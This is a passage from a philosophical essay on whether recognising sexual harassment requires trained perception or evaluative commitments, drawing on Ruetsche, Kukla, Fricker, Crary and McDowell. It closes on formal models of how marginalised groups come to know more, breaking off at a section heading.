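Ruetsche contrasts this with the view that scientific justification consists entirely in following rules that any rational person could follow. Her example of that view is Bayesianism, on which people hold hypotheses with various degrees of confidence and revise them by a fixed rule. If *H* is a hypothesis and *E* is some new evidence, a person's new confidence in *H* should be

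*P*(*H* given *E*) = *P*(*E* given *H*) × *P*(*H*) / *P*(*E*),

where each *P* on the right is her confidence before she got the evidence. People may start with very different opinions, but enough shared evidence will usually bring them together unless they began with complete certainty.

Suppose the first observer starts out 60% confident that the supervisor is harassing the woman, and the second starts out 10% confident. Both then take note of ten incidents, each twice as likely if he is harassing her as if he isn't, whatever happened in the others. The first observer's confidence rises to 99.9% and the second's to 99.1%. Now suppose the second observer doesn't take note of the incidents. He sees the woman use the stairs whenever the supervisor is waiting for the lift, but it doesn't strike him as evidence of anything. His confidence stays at 10%, even though he has followed the rule perfectly.

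A defender of the rules might reply that noticing is admirable but isn't part of justification. On this view, Herschel's noticing supplies evidence, while the theory of knowledge is about how evidence justifies belief. Ruetsche answers with two simplified stories from the history of science. In the first, archaeologists of the 1970s think of prehistoric people as hunters of bison and mammoth, and wonder how they survived once the big animals were gone. Other archaeologists, in a low-status specialty made up largely of women, have studied the worn edges of stone tools and found that many of the tools were for foraging, so these people had not lived on big game alone. The leading theorists may have responded flawlessly to the evidence they had, but they were still at fault for ignoring what their less prestigious colleagues had found.

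In the second story, primatologists after the Second World War spend most of their field time watching aggressive males and accept the theory about male dominance that best fits what they have seen. Later primatologists, many of them women, also watch the rest of the troop and develop theories that better fit the wider evidence. Ruetsche argues that no rule for weighing evidence can lead people to a theory nobody has thought of, based on observations nobody has made.

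The stories show that habits of noticing affect what a community can justify, but they don't go as far as Kukla's claim. Once a primatologist has written down what the females in a troop were doing, a colleague with different habits can read her notes and weigh them by the ordinary rules, which Ruetsche doesn't challenge. The primatologist's history helped her find the evidence, but the evidence is now available to her colleague too. Kukla needs cases like the radiologist's, where someone without the training can look at the scan and still not see what it is evidence for.

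Ruetsche thinks gender could be one of the things that shape a second nature in some fields at some times. She distinguishes a moderate version of this idea, in which gender affects what a person is able to notice or imagine, from a dramatic one, in which gender determines it. The case of the primatologists supports at most the moderate version. Many of them were women, but many had also been influenced by the women's movement, and we can't tell which made the difference. Ruetsche gives some weight to consciousness-raising, which men could take part in. Almost half of the archaeologists Alison Wylie discusses said they had no connection with feminism, which points more towards the experience of being a woman. Neither case suggests that men were unable to learn to see the same things.

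### What plays the part of the biopsy

If the radiologist sees a tumour, her colleagues can check by having a surgeon remove a piece of tissue and a pathologist examine it under a microscope. The pathologist also relies on trained perception, since the patient would see only coloured blobs through the same microscope. The biopsy is still a good check because the pathologist's training and material differ from the radiologist's, so they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Tumours also grow and make people ill, which anybody can notice.

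Kukla took a similar view two years later. Kukla (2008) describes objectivity as "epistemic accountability to the real", which means that people's judgments must be assessed against how things are. The essay, *Naturalizing objectivity*, treats which standpoints do best in a particular inquiry as at least as much an empirical question as a conceptual one, so we have to look at how the inquirers work and how they are connected to what they study.

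Olkowski, in *The Cogito and the Limits of Neo-materialism and Naturalized Objectivity*, asks how a scientist could then find out that she is wrong. Olkowski reads Kukla as answering that different bodies of practice assess one another, so nobody needs a position above them all. Olkowski objects that the competing practices may be variations on a single structure, and that nobody inside them could detect this. She also says that many scientists, especially physicists, mean more by "objective" than repeatable results, since they believe in an external world whose properties don't depend on us.

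The second objection is weak, because Kukla's definition already refers to the real. A person can believe firmly in an independent world and still be able to check her beliefs about it only by using other trained people and their instruments. The first objection is more serious, since it is Harding's problem of shared error again. In 1975, personnel directors and judges had very different training, but both tended to treat a boss's advances as a private matter. A third profession with the same idea would not have helped, but lawyers who had worked on racial harassment did because they brought a different one.

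According to Olkowski, Kukla also holds that inquirers must try to minimise the traces of themselves in their results so that others can reproduce those results. This need not be a return to the aperspectival ideal if "others" means people with the relevant training. Radiologists should be able to reproduce one another's readings, but a reading isn't defective just because the patient can't reproduce it.

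Someone can partly check a perception of harassment, much as a biopsy checks a diagnosis, by asking the woman in confidence and finding out what happened to others who turned the supervisor down. Someone can also tell him to stop and see what he does. Any of this evidence might show that the first observer is mistaken, and she should want to know about it.

These checks are worse than a biopsy for practical reasons. Kate Harps's boss recorded what was wrong with her typing and so could shape the evidence, whereas a tumour can't alter the pathologist's slides. The woman may also be too frightened to answer honestly, or she may blame herself, as Harps did. Like a test of the observers' predictions, these checks don't settle how much her vulnerability matters.

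### Telling skill from prejudice

Suppose a store detective glances at a Black teenager and judges that the teenager is planning to steal something. The detective has done the job for twenty years, older colleagues taught him what to look for, and his coworkers agree with his judgment. He makes it without reasoning, and to him it feels exactly like seeing. It meets every requirement of Sellars's account except reliability, and he is sure it is reliable too, because he remembers the thieves he has caught.

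Ruetsche's theory is right about the detective. She says a capacity counts as a way of knowing because it effectively promotes the aims of inquiry, for example by sorting beliefs that fit the evidence from those that don't. If the detective's hunches don't do this, they are not a skill, however much training went into them. But this is only a definition, and the detective can accept it without suspecting that his hunches fail to meet it.

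To find out whether the detective has any skill, someone has to check the people he ignores. Suppose he searches 100 Black teenagers who look suspicious to him and finds stolen goods on four of them. If searching 100 Black teenagers who didn't look suspicious would also have turned up four thieves, he has no skill. He won't learn this from his own work, because he doesn't search people who look innocent to him. A radiologist, by contrast, learns of some of her mistakes when patients she wrongly cleared come back ill. The first observer of the supervisor is more like the detective. If she hears only from women whose cases already looked like harassment to her, she won't find out what she has missed, and if she never asks those women whether they minded, she won't discover her false alarms.

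Another test is to change one feature of the scene at a time. We could show the detective two films of the same behaviour, one with a Black actor and one with a white actor. If only the Black actor looks suspicious to him, he is responding to skin colour. We could show the first observer the same remarks coming from a supervisor whose politics she likes, which should make no difference to her judgment. We could also show her a version in which the woman could easily get another job and has often told the man to leave her alone, which should make some difference. An observer who responded to the man's politics and not to the woman's circumstances would be showing prejudice.

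This test requires us to know which features should matter. People agree about that for shoplifting because they agree about what shoplifting is. But the second observer may not accept that the woman's difficulty in refusing should change how we judge the remarks. He could say that the first observer's consistent response to that difficulty only shows how thorough her training has been.

A less clear-cut example comes from primatology. Ruetsche quotes Donna Haraway on DeVore and Jay, two students of the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn. DeVore "literally saw" baboon troops organised around males. Jay saw that infants were a key centre of attention among langurs, but this hardly appeared in her main conclusions because other things had priority in the accepted theory. Both had trained eyes, and Haraway uses the language of seeing for both. They were watching different species, so both could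 have been right. Someone with different perceptual habits would have to watch the same baboons to determine whether DeVore was perceptive or prejudiced.

The philosopher Helen Longino recommends roughly this, and Ruetsche adopts her view. Longino thinks a community is more objective when it contains more points of view and allows criticism of the assumptions that most of its members share. The detective's shop would be more objective by this standard if his managers listened to the teenagers he stops. Ruetsche adds that it is hard to know in advance what kind of people such criticism needs. Peter Railton has suggested that groups of arrogant, overcommitted rivals might be even better at exposing one another's errors than the patient, humble people who seem suited to it.

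### Can anyone take the training?

The patient could, in principle, go to medical school and learn to read his own scans. A defender of the original assumption may therefore say that the radiologist's warrant is open to everyone. Toole's version of aperspectivalism allows this reply. It requires only that other people *could* have the evidence, or could rationally infer what it is because they could know what having it is like. In Toole's example, I can tell you are cold from how you behave because I have been cold myself. By this standard, a man who has been afraid of losing a job may well have access to much of what the woman in the office is going through.

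But this assumption is much weaker than the one Kukla attacked. It says that a warrant is available to everyone who receives the same inputs, reasons properly and has the right training. The sceptic had argued that because the second observer finds no justification for calling the conduct harassment, there isn't any. To argue this from the weaker assumption, he would first have to show that the second observer has the right training.

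Kukla keeps universal access as a "regulative ideal", a goal that guides how people inquire and communicate even if they never fully reach it. Someone can be entitled to a belief before that goal is reached, so the first observer can know that the supervisor is harassing the woman while half the office disagrees. But if we take the ideal seriously, the observer should try to help the others see it, for example by pointing out when the woman started taking the stairs, and should listen if they think she has misread something. The others should make an effort to look.

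This seems to me the right way to think about access, except that it doesn't tell us who should be teaching whom.

The detective can also train newcomers to see what he sees, and they may become very good at agreeing with him. But a response can be taught even if it is not a response to anything real.

Medical school is also open to newcomers in a way that a personal history isn't, since a man can't go back and spend twenty years as a waitress. Ruetsche's 2004 article discusses the "radical claim", made by some feminists, that people can get certain kinds of warrant only by having lived certain kinds of lives. But the radiologist's case doesn't support the idea that only one kind of life can provide such warrant, and the history of harassment counts against it. The bartenders who helped Connie Korbel had learned what her employer was like by watching him, not by being in her position. Kukla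 speaks of *contingent* properties, and the argument from trained perception establishes a contingent advantage, not an in-principle one.

Kukla has since kept to the main point. In the abstract of a 2021 chapter, listed on PhilPeople, Kukla describes much of current epistemology as driven by "moral panic" over the worry that no practice or standard is independent of people's social situation. Kukla accepts that none is, but denies that this threatens any usable notion of objectivity.

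The comparison with radiology is least useful for the content of the training. A medical student can learn to recognise tumours without caring whether patients live, and someone equally indifferent could check her results. Learning to recognise harassment may involve coming to care whether a woman can refuse. If so, the second observer might decline the training because he rejects part of what it teaches, and its graduates could not show him he is wrong just by pointing to their record of accurate predictions.

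## Whether harassment can be recognised without evaluative commitments, 2001 to 2023

Alice Crary has argued since 2001 that someone indifferent to women's position at work cannot learn to recognise harassment the way an indifferent medical student can learn to recognise tumours. If they could, the values of an observer who does care would matter mainly because they make her pay attention, and the indifferent observer could find out everything she knows without adopting them. Crary later used this argument against a better-known account, which holds that the problem before the 1970s was that people lacked a concept of harassment.

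### A missing concept or a refused one

The British philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "hermeneutical injustice" in *Powerlessness and Social Interpretation* (2006) for a wrong that unequal power does to people trying to understand their own lives. ("Hermeneutical" means related to interpretation.) In her book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), she says it occurs when "a gap in collective interpretive resources" puts someone at an unfair disadvantage in making sense of their social experiences.

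The gap in shared concepts is not in itself an injustice. A man whose illness no doctor yet understands may be unable to explain why he behaves oddly, but Fricker thinks he is merely unlucky. Women had a complaint because the gap arose from their having little part in law, journalism, politics and the other activities in which a society works out those concepts.

Fricker's main example is Carmita Wood, who could not make the unemployment office understand why she had quit. Bartlett (2022), in *Children and Marginalization*, writes that people in this position can think about or discuss such experiences "only inchoately at best". This claim is too strong for Connie Korbel, who understood her own employer well and had missed only the wider pattern.

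Fricker writes as though a society had one stock of concepts, which either contains the one a person needs or doesn't. Several philosophers have objected to this, including José Medina, who calls for a more pluralistic account in *Imposed Silences and Shared Hermeneutical Responsibilities* (2013). A group may already have an adequate concept that other people refuse to use.

In *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice* (2012), Gaile Pohlhaus calls this refusal willful hermeneutical ignorance. Concept Cartography's *willful hermeneutical ignorance* quotes a definition by which people in dominant positions "continue to misunderstand and misinterpret the world" even though marginalised people have offered them better concepts. Pohlhaus explains the refusal by combining two ways in which knowers are social. They occupy different positions, and they depend on one another. In Korbel's restaurant,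 for example, the owner did not need a word for what he did on Friday nights and had some reason to dislike one. The waitresses could have worked out a word among themselves, but a complaint succeeds only if the person who hears it is willing to use the same concepts.

Kristie Dotson made a related objection in the same year, which Crary discusses in *The methodological is political*. Fricker allows that a hearer can be innocent when everything around him seems to confirm a prejudice, because only an "exceptional" thinker would see through it. Dotson replies that this excuses people who keep themselves ignorant of concepts that others already have. She calls what they do contributory injustice and blames the hearer for it, where Fricker would blame the way society has excluded the speaker's group.

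Each explanation fits part of the history. Wood and the women in Ithaca were looking for a word. Paulette Barnes already had the concept of discrimination, but the judge in her case would not apply it.

Rejecting a group's concept isn't always a mistake. Suppose the men in a declining factory town find it humiliating to take orders from a woman, and invent the word "unmanning" for it. The men are poor and nobody asks their opinion. When they complain to the owner that their new supervisor is unmanning them, he says there is no such offence. He understands how they feel and thinks, correctly, that she has done nothing wrong, so he isn't being wilfully ignorant. To accuse someone of ignorance for rejecting the concept of sexual harassment, we therefore need to know that it is a better concept than "unmanning". Crary complains that Fricker quotes Susan Brownmiller's story of how the women chose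 the word "harassment" but doesn't ask why it was the right one.

### Crary's argument in steps

Crary starts from a remark by the British philosopher Jean Grimshaw, who wrote in 1986 that the new term amounted to a proposal to see certain kinds of sexual attention as "an unpleasant, intrusive and coercive imposition". Grimshaw thought the term had a "double function" because it both evaluates the attention and describes it by analogy, for instance between what a secretary goes through in her office and what young Black people go through with the police. A policeman who asks a teenager where he is going has asked an ordinary question, but it stops being one if he asks every day, the teenager can't walk away, and both know what could happen if the teenager answers rudely. The secretary is in a similar position with her boss.

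Crary developed this thought in an article of 2001, in her book *Beyond Moral Judgment* (2007) and again in 2018. Applied to Catharine MacKinnon's supervisor, it goes roughly as follows:

1. The supervisor's conduct is harassment because it is threatening, and not merely because it is sexual or annoying.
2. It is threatening because the woman is much more vulnerable than he is. She has more to lose if she objects, and people are less likely to believe her.
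3. To see the conduct as threatening, an observer needs a sense of why this vulnerability matters.
4. This sense is part of applying the concept. Nobody can first pick out the harassment in neutral terms and then add disapproval as a separate step.
5. The judgment still has to answer to what the supervisor did and to the woman's circumstances, so it can be wrong.
6. Therefore some real features of social life can be recognised only from an ethical perspective.

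Step 1 needs a small correction. Most victims in the federal survey of 1980 did not expect to suffer for refusing, so "threatening" has to cover conduct that takes advantage of a woman's weak position even if she isn't afraid. Grimshaw's phrase "intrusive and coercive" is more accurate. Step 2 is a claim about how power works, which people can check by looking at who loses pay, shifts or jobs. Step 5 is also right, since evidence that the woman enjoyed the remarks would require the first observer to change her mind.

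Step 3 is less clear, because a vulnerability can matter in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, it matters because losing a job is bad for the person who loses it. The second observer surely knows this, as he would hate to lose his own. Crary must therefore mean the strong sense, in which the woman's difficulty in refusing should change what we think of the supervisor's remarks. The second observer does not hold this view, but a sceptic will call it a moral opinion and deny that anyone needs it to see what is going on. The argument then depends on step 4, which denies that the opinion can be separated from the seeing.

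Crary distinguishes her conclusion from that of poststructuralist feminists, who also reject neutrality, but give up any full claim to objectivity along with it. She thinks they share their opponents' assumption that objectivity, if we could have it, would require neutrality. In the interview *Wittgenstein and Feminism* (Crary and Provost 2022), she calls the conception of the world that goes with this assumption "narrower objectivity". On her own "wider" conception, getting things into view is an engaged activity that takes "experienced judgment and perspectival flexibility". The wider conception allows for step 6, but it doesn't establish whether harassment must be seen in this way.

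She also argues politically that the demand for neutrality is "fatal to feminist politics". It may be, but a view can be politically damaging and still be true. In *Social Criticism, Moral Reasoning and the Literary Form*, Tsilipakos examines Crary's recent work and complains that critical social thought occupies a position between knowledge and practical action, which people assume is coherent because the issues are so pressing. To avoid this objection, step 4 has to be defended on philosophical grounds.

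### Why correcting prejudice may not be enough

According to Crary, Fricker keeps a neutral idea of reason, on which premises that support a conclusion do so whatever anyone feels about them. On this view, feelings may help or hinder a thinker, but they are never part of grasping that something is so.

Most of Fricker's book is about testimonial injustice, which occurs when prejudice leads a hearer to believe a speaker less than he should. On Crary's reading, Fricker thinks hearers judge credibility mainly by stereotypes, meaning generalisations about how reliable a group's members are. Social scientists can check whether a stereotype is accurate. A prejudiced hearer relies on an inaccurate stereotype without proper regard for the evidence, and should try to neutralise its effect.

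The personnel director who asked only whether Kate Harps's boss was touching her could give up every false belief about how often secretaries lie and accept everything she says about the boss's complaints. He may still think the boss is being fussy, since disbelief was never his problem. Fricker could add that he lacks the concept of sexual harassment, but that still leaves open what makes the concept apply, which she doesn't explain. Crary is right about this omission, although it doesn't follow that the director needs an ethical sensitivity, since he might only need MacKinnon's facts about who controls whose job.

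Fricker insists that emotions can be about things and can be part of how we understand them. Crary grants this but says it falls short of what feminists need, because feeling can work closely with reason without being part of it. An example shows why this difference is more than verbal. The first observer's alarm on the woman's behalf makes her notice that the woman takes the stairs whenever the supervisor is waiting for the lift. She writes down everything she has noticed and gives the notes to a colleague who feels no alarm. If the colleague can work out from the notes that the supervisor is harassing the woman, the alarm led the first observer to evidence that anyone can use, and the example does not count against the neutral idea of reason. For the example to support Crary, the colleague must understand every line and still be unable to see that the notes describe harassment.

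### Whether the cases have anything in common

The best reason to think that recognising harassment requires evaluative commitments comes from the philosopher John McDowell. In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), he argued that nobody can write down what a good person knows as rules that someone without her outlook could follow to the same conclusions. Crary stresses that this is a claim about the kind of knowledge a good person has, and not just about the number of rules it would take to write it down. Two years later, in an article on rule-following, McDowell applied the idea to particular evaluative concepts. He suggested that the things to which a thick concept applies may form no recognisable group for someone who doesn't understand the evaluation.

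The acts that people have counted as sexual harassment have practically nothing in common as movements and sounds. They include a man holding back a waitress's wages until the end of the evening, another criticising a secretary's typing, a third mailing a colleague a long letter, and several miners stripping a woman and covering her with grease. A football coach who smacks a player on the buttocks isn't harassing him, but he is harassing his secretary if he does the same to her. Someone who had no idea why anybody would mind such acts could memorise a thousand correctly labelled cases and still mislabel the next one.

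Given complete neutral descriptions of those cases of harassment, *D*₁ to *D*₁₀₀₀, he could truly say that conduct is harassment if it fits any of them. But this rule won't help him classify case 1,001 unless that case is an exact copy of an earlier one. McDowell can accept that any two cases that differ in whether they are harassment also differ in some neutral way, but he argues that we can't tell from the neutral differences which of them count.

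American law gives him some support. Employers, judges and officials have had strong reasons to want a rule that a personnel department could apply mechanically, but the standard they ended up with depends on whether conduct interferes "unreasonably" with work, whether the environment is "hostile", and what a "reasonable person" in the plaintiff's position would think.

However, the cases look like a jumble partly because the descriptions omit so much. MacKinnon described them in terms of what people want, what they control and what they would lose by refusing. A man wants sex or deference from a woman who doesn't want to give it, and uses his power over her work to press her. Described this way, the cases of the waitress, the secretary and the coach's secretary look rather similar, and nobody has to approve or disapprove of anything to use the description. A neutral vocabulary that includes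 wants and powers can describe much more than one limited to movements, and the second observer is entitled to use it.

The formula doesn't cover every case, though. Frieda Myers's co-workers in the Kentucky mine weren't her bosses and wanted her to leave, so we have to add something about driving women out of a job. Susan Madar said at the speak-out that employers had passed her over because men didn't find her attractive. Whether we extend the formula to her will probably depend on whether we think she suffered the same kind of wrong as the others. McDowell seems right about such extensions. We can apply the formula to the usual cases without any particular feelings, but to extend it sensibly we need to know what the concept is for.

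People can also extend a concept badly. Morgan (2024) argues that changes to existing concepts can bring back injustices that people thought they had resolved. For example, if an office uses "harassment" for every remark that anyone dislikes, people there may stop paying attention when a woman says her boss is harassing her.

### Splitting the concept in two

The Oxford moral philosopher R. M. Hare held that words like "courageous" have two separable parts, one that describes and one that commends or condemns. We can say that a soldier disregarded his own safety to protect other people without praising him. In the same way, "sexual harassment" might mean "using power over someone's work to press unwanted sexual attention on her", together with condemnation of anyone who does it. A person could then accept the description without the condemnation.

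Hare's analysis helps the second observer only if he agrees that the supervisor is using his power to press unwanted attention on the woman, and sees nothing wrong with it. He could then accept the description and reject the first observer's disapproval. But he usually rejects the description too. He says that the supervisor is flirting, which suggests that the woman can turn the supervisor down without serious consequences. If she can't, the second observer is mistaken, and Hare's analysis lets us state his mistake in neutral terms. So even if step 4 is false, he may well be missing something real.

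Simon Blackburn, a British philosopher who defends a view in Hare's tradition, replied to McDowell in 1981. He argued that people laugh at all sorts of things, and we may be unable to say what these have in common except that we laugh at them. It doesn't follow that we are detecting a property, being funny, that was there before anybody laughed. If our reactions group these things together, we should expect to find no pattern in them that can be described in neutral terms. The point is a good one, and it limits how much McDowell's argument can support Crary's. McDowell's argument shows, at most, that someone who doesn't understand the evaluation couldn't predict how people will use "harassment". We need some other way to decide whether harassment is more like the greenness of a leaf or the funniness of a stumble that amused one child.

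Blackburn has another objection, which should worry feminists more. In *Ruling Passions* (1998), he considers men who call women "cute". They may agree about which women are cute, and feel that they can simply see it. Blackburn thinks that to say what is wrong with these men, we have to separate what they respond to, such as a childlike or submissive manner, from their admiration for it. If we refuse to separate these, we can only say that the men perceive cuteness and we don't.

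MacKinnon's example contains an even better case, because the supervisor implies that the woman is "loose". This is also a thick concept, since it both describes a woman's sexual behaviour and condemns her for it. He and his friends may agree perfectly about which other women are loose. Someone who had never heard of sexual shame could not learn to apply the word as they do from any list of clothes, dates and remarks. By the reasoning that supported "harassment", looseness would be a real feature of women that only people with the supervisor's values can see.

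We can distinguish "harassment" from "loose" by asking what each concept leads people to expect. A man who thinks a woman is loose expects her to welcome his advances, and he can find out that she doesn't. People who thought their colleagues were suffering harassment expected to find women who had lost pay or left their jobs for refusing a boss, and they found a great many. Crary could say instead that we reject "loose" because we understand women's lives better than the supervisor does, and that this understanding is itself ethical. That is true as far as it goes, but he would say the same about his own understanding. Comparing expectations helps more, but we can do it only if we can state part of what the concepts imply in terms that the supervisor also accepts. A complete ban on separating description from evaluation would therefore deprive feminists of one of their best arguments against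 him.

### Whether any words are neutral

To avoid all this, a sceptic may propose describing the office in neutral words, without "harassment" or "loose". Crary's dispute with David Beaver and Jason Stanley began with a similar proposal about politics. In 2018 she accused Stanley of treating emotional and partisan speech as an inherently defective tool, which people may need temporarily to clear away prejudice but should drop once neutral debate is possible.

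Crary is a little hard on Stanley. In *How Propaganda Works*, Stanley (2015) calls a proposal reasonable if it appears so from the perspective of each citizen, and says that reasonableness presupposes empathy. A debate among empathetic people isn't neutral in every sense. Still, Eric Swanson also found the book cautious. In *Critical Notice of How Propaganda Works*, Swanson (2016) thought it radical as political philosophy but "methodologically conservative" in its epistemology and philosophy of language.

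Stanley sided with her against neutrality in his next work on the subject, *Neutrality* (Beaver and Stanley 2021). He and Beaver argue that a critique of propaganda can't consist in clearing the way to a neutral exchange of reasons, because speech doesn't work like that. Such a critique would, they add, discredit almost every protest movement in history, and the Ithaca speak-out would have been among them.

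Beaver and Stanley argue from a theory of meaning on which every word belongs to practices of using it and carries the associations of those practices. Two years later, in *The Politics of Language* (2023), they develop this theory against the German logician Gottlob Frege, who said that "This dog howled the whole night" and "This cur howled the whole night" express the same thought. For Frege, the contempt in "cur" is only tone and makes no difference to whether the sentence is true. Beaver and Stanley reply that even "dog" has a tone, since it is less pretentious than "canine" and appears in many gloomy idioms. They can't find any neutral counterpart for words like "cruel" and "selfish". If we take the criticism out of "selfish", they think, we get a different concept and not a neutral version of the same one.

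That is an objection to Hare, but it gives little support to the first observer, because "flirting" isn't neutral either. It suggests something light-hearted that both people can enjoy. If every word is evaluative, both observers' words are, and we need another reason to prefer hers. The plainness of the word "dog" also doesn't help anyone tell a dog from a fox.

The Washington Examiner's *Jason Stanley and the woke theory of language*, a hostile review of Beaver and Stanley's book, objects that neutrality comes in degrees. This seems right, since "He touched her behind" is more neutral than either "He harassed her" or "He flirted with her", and people who disagree about the last two descriptions can usually agree on the first. Beaver and Stanley also argue that neutrality is a bad ideal because we can't achieve it, and what we ought to do must be possible. But mapmakers can try to reduce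 distortion even though no flat map of the earth is free of it.

Crary's *Neutrality, Critique, and Social Visibility* replied to Beaver and Stanley's 2021 article in the same issue. By this point all three agree that criticism of oppressive arrangements shouldn't try to exclude people's social perspectives. But Crary thinks the ideal of neutrality does two kinds of damage, and that Beaver and Stanley address only the first. It hides the fact that every speaker speaks from a particular position, and it makes people dismiss what someone has learned from her position as irrational, or as not knowledge at all. A theory of meaning can correct the first error, but she thinks the second requires us to rethink what we mean by "objectivity" and "truth".

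She is right that their theory leaves this open, because showing that all speech comes from a perspective doesn't show that any perspective helps people see things. Beaver and Stanley acknowledge in a footnote that their 2023 book doesn't directly respond to her criticisms, but they credit her with making them reflect more on standpoint epistemology.

### The observer who doesn't share the values

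Henry Schiller, in *‘Good Vibrations’*, a critical notice of the book, accepts that "cruel" is an evaluative concept but denies that everyone who uses it has to evaluate. He can say dispassionately that Sheila doesn't think Rita is cruel, which describes Sheila's values and not his own. He concludes that people commit themselves to values through the inquiries they take part in, and not just by using certain concepts. The Sheila example is too weak to refute Crary, since reporting whether someone else sees harassment is different from recognising it. But Schiller also mentions a chef who concludes that a dish is delicious from the reactions of people eating it, and who therefore applies the concept himself.

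In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), which made the term "thick concept" popular, Bernard Williams largely accepted McDowell's view that no neutral formula captures such concepts. But he thought that an outsider, such as an anthropologist, can learn to use a community's thick concepts correctly without sharing its values, though the outsider must see their evaluative point in imagination. He allowed that the community's members can have knowledge when they use these concepts, although it would not belong to what he called the absolute conception of the world.

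Suppose companies pay a lawyer to tell them which complaints of harassment are justified. He has handled hundreds. He knows what to ask about shifts, references, rent and who reports to whom, and he can tell from the answers why a woman laughed at a joke she hated. He feels nothing about any of it, and privately thinks people who can't look after themselves deserve what they get. When he hears about the supervisor MacKinnon describes, he says at once that the man is harassing the woman and that the company had better stop him.

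It would be strange to deny that the lawyer knows the supervisor is harassing the woman, when a sympathetic colleague who is right less often counts as knowing. Crary could compare him with the chef and say that he only knows what jurors would call it. That would be a fair description of someone who had merely memorised verdicts, but this lawyer works from the woman's situation and gets new cases right before any juror has heard of them. He can also see his mistake when someone tells him that he misunderstood her position.

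Harassers themselves are a harder problem for Crary. Korbel's employer had evidently noticed how much she needed her pay, which mattered to him because he could use it. A man who picks out the employees who can't afford to refuse him may see their vulnerability more clearly than any of their friends do. Though some harassers see the vulnerability and deceive themselves about the abuse, others know very well what they are doing, which is partly why we blame them.

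So step 4 is too strong if it means that only people committed to the relevant values can recognise harassment. The lawyer and the sympathetic colleague both understand why being unable to refuse is bad for the woman and why that could count against the supervisor. This understanding isn't neutral in the aperspectival sense, since it takes imagination and some experience of what people fear and resent. A being with no wants or fears could not acquire it from a table of wages. It still follows that some real features of social life can be recognised only by people who can take up an ethical perspective, whether or not they adopt it as their own.

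This weaker conclusion is also easier to reconcile with objectivity, because it allows people who do not share the first observer's values to check her judgment. The lawyer, for example, might tell her that she has misjudged the woman's position, and he has no sympathy for the woman that could have misled him. If only people who shared the observer's values could check her judgment, she would have little reason to listen to critics who did not share them.

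Evaluative commitments still affect who looks for harassment. The lawyer learned his trade from cases other people had fought, and he uses a concept he would have had no reason to invent. The women at the speak-out compared their experiences because they minded what had happened to them. If nobody had minded, he would have had no pattern of complaints to study. A society may therefore need some people who hold these values to discover harassment, even if not everyone who later recognises it has to share them.

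The argument also leaves open whether the lawyer is missing a fact when he says that the supervisor is harassing the woman and then shrugs. Most of us think he is getting something wrong, even though he has recognised the harassment. Either he is missing a further fact, that the harassment matters, or there is no such fact and his attitudes differ from ours. Crary's wider conception of objectivity allows for such a fact, but her argument about harassment doesn't prove that there is one.

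Neither version of the argument restricts the knowledge to women, since Crary's requires a sensitivity and the weaker one requires only an ability to understand that sensitivity. A man who has always been able to quit any job may have to make an effort that a waitress doesn't, but so may a woman who has always been lucky with her bosses.

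## Models of how marginal groups come to know more, 2020 to 2023

Even if anyone can learn to recognise harassment, some people may be much more likely to do so than others. Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024) lists three reasons why oppressed people might know more about their own oppression: they have more informative experiences of it, more incentive to learn about it, and more contact with other people who know about it. The paper takes the third reason from Dror.

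Three formal models make reasons like these precise enough to examine. Jingyi Wu models who learns from whom, David Kinney and Liam Kofi Bright model what people have an incentive not to know, and Catharine Saint-Croix models how people interpret evidence.

### Learning from people who don't listen

A woman makes a suggestion in a meeting and nobody responds, but ten minutes later a man suggests the same thing and everyone is impressed. Wu, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, mentions a law professor who counted more than ten such incidents in faculty meetings. People with less power usually have to listen to those with more, so often only one side fails to listen. Wu (2022), in *Epistemic advantage on the margin*, asks whether this imbalance alone could give the ignored group better beliefs.

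In Wu's computer simulations, a group of agents choose repeatedly between two options, A and B. They all know that A succeeds half the time, but not whether B is slightly better or slightly worse. B is in fact better. Each agent starts with a random degree of confidence that B is better. In every round, agents who are more than 50% confident try B a fixed number of times, while the rest try A. Then they share their results. The options could be two drugs or, in Wu's example, two explanations of why a company hired someone.

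The agents revise their confidence by Bayes' rule. Suppose B succeeds with probability *p* if it is the better option and 1 − *p* if it is the worse one. After *s* successes and *f* failures with B, the odds that it is better become

new odds = old odds × (*p* / (1 − *p*))ˢ⁻ᶠ.

If *p* is 60%, each success multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each failure divides them by 1.5. Suppose an agent starts at almost exactly even odds and gets six successes in ten trials. She has two more successes than failures, so her odds are multiplied by 1.5², or 2.25, and her confidence rises from 50% to 69%. If she also counts another group's six successes in ten trials, her confidence reaches 84%.

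The two groups in the model differ only in that marginal agents count everybody's results, while dominant agents count only their own group's. Wu ran the simulation 10,000 times for each combination of settings, with 3 to 18 agents, between a sixth and two-thirds of them marginal, 1 to 20 trials per round, and a true success rate for B of 51% to 80%. In every setting the marginal group reached the truth more often than the dominant group. It also reached it faster, and its members chose B more often along the way.

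The difference in accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the marginal group could hardly have ended up less accurate than the dominant group. Whenever the dominant group becomes convinced that B is better, the marginal group sees its results and becomes convinced too. In some runs the dominant group gives up on B while the marginal group becomes over 99% sure that B is better. The reverse can't last, because the marginal agents would keep seeing the dominant group's successes.

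More surprisingly, the marginal group usually also did better than a community in which everyone listened to everyone. Suppose, for example, that Ann, from the marginal group, and Bob, from the dominant one, both start out 75% confident in B. Each is unlucky in the first round and gets only four successes in ten. If each counts both results, their confidence drops to 37% and they switch to A. Trying A teaches them nothing about B, so they never discover their mistake.

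If Bob ignores Ann's result, his confidence drops only to 57%, and he keeps trying B. Suppose he then gets six in ten, which is the average. Ann had given up on B when her confidence fell to 37%, but his new result raises it to 57%, and she starts trying B again. Ignoring her result kept Bob experimenting long enough to correct her.

Kevin Zollman had found a similar effect in 2007. Communities with fewer connections learned the truth more slowly but more often, because they were less likely to abandon a good option after poor early results. Rosenstock and colleagues tested a wider range of settings in 2017 and found no such effect in a considerable part of that range. Wu's version also has exceptions, mainly when B is so much better than A that everyone finds out within about three rounds.

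The ignored group benefits, but the population as a whole reaches the truth less often, and more slowly, than if everyone had listened. This is because the dominant agents learn only from each other, so they behave like a smaller community, and smaller communities in these models are wrong more often.

### One-way traffic

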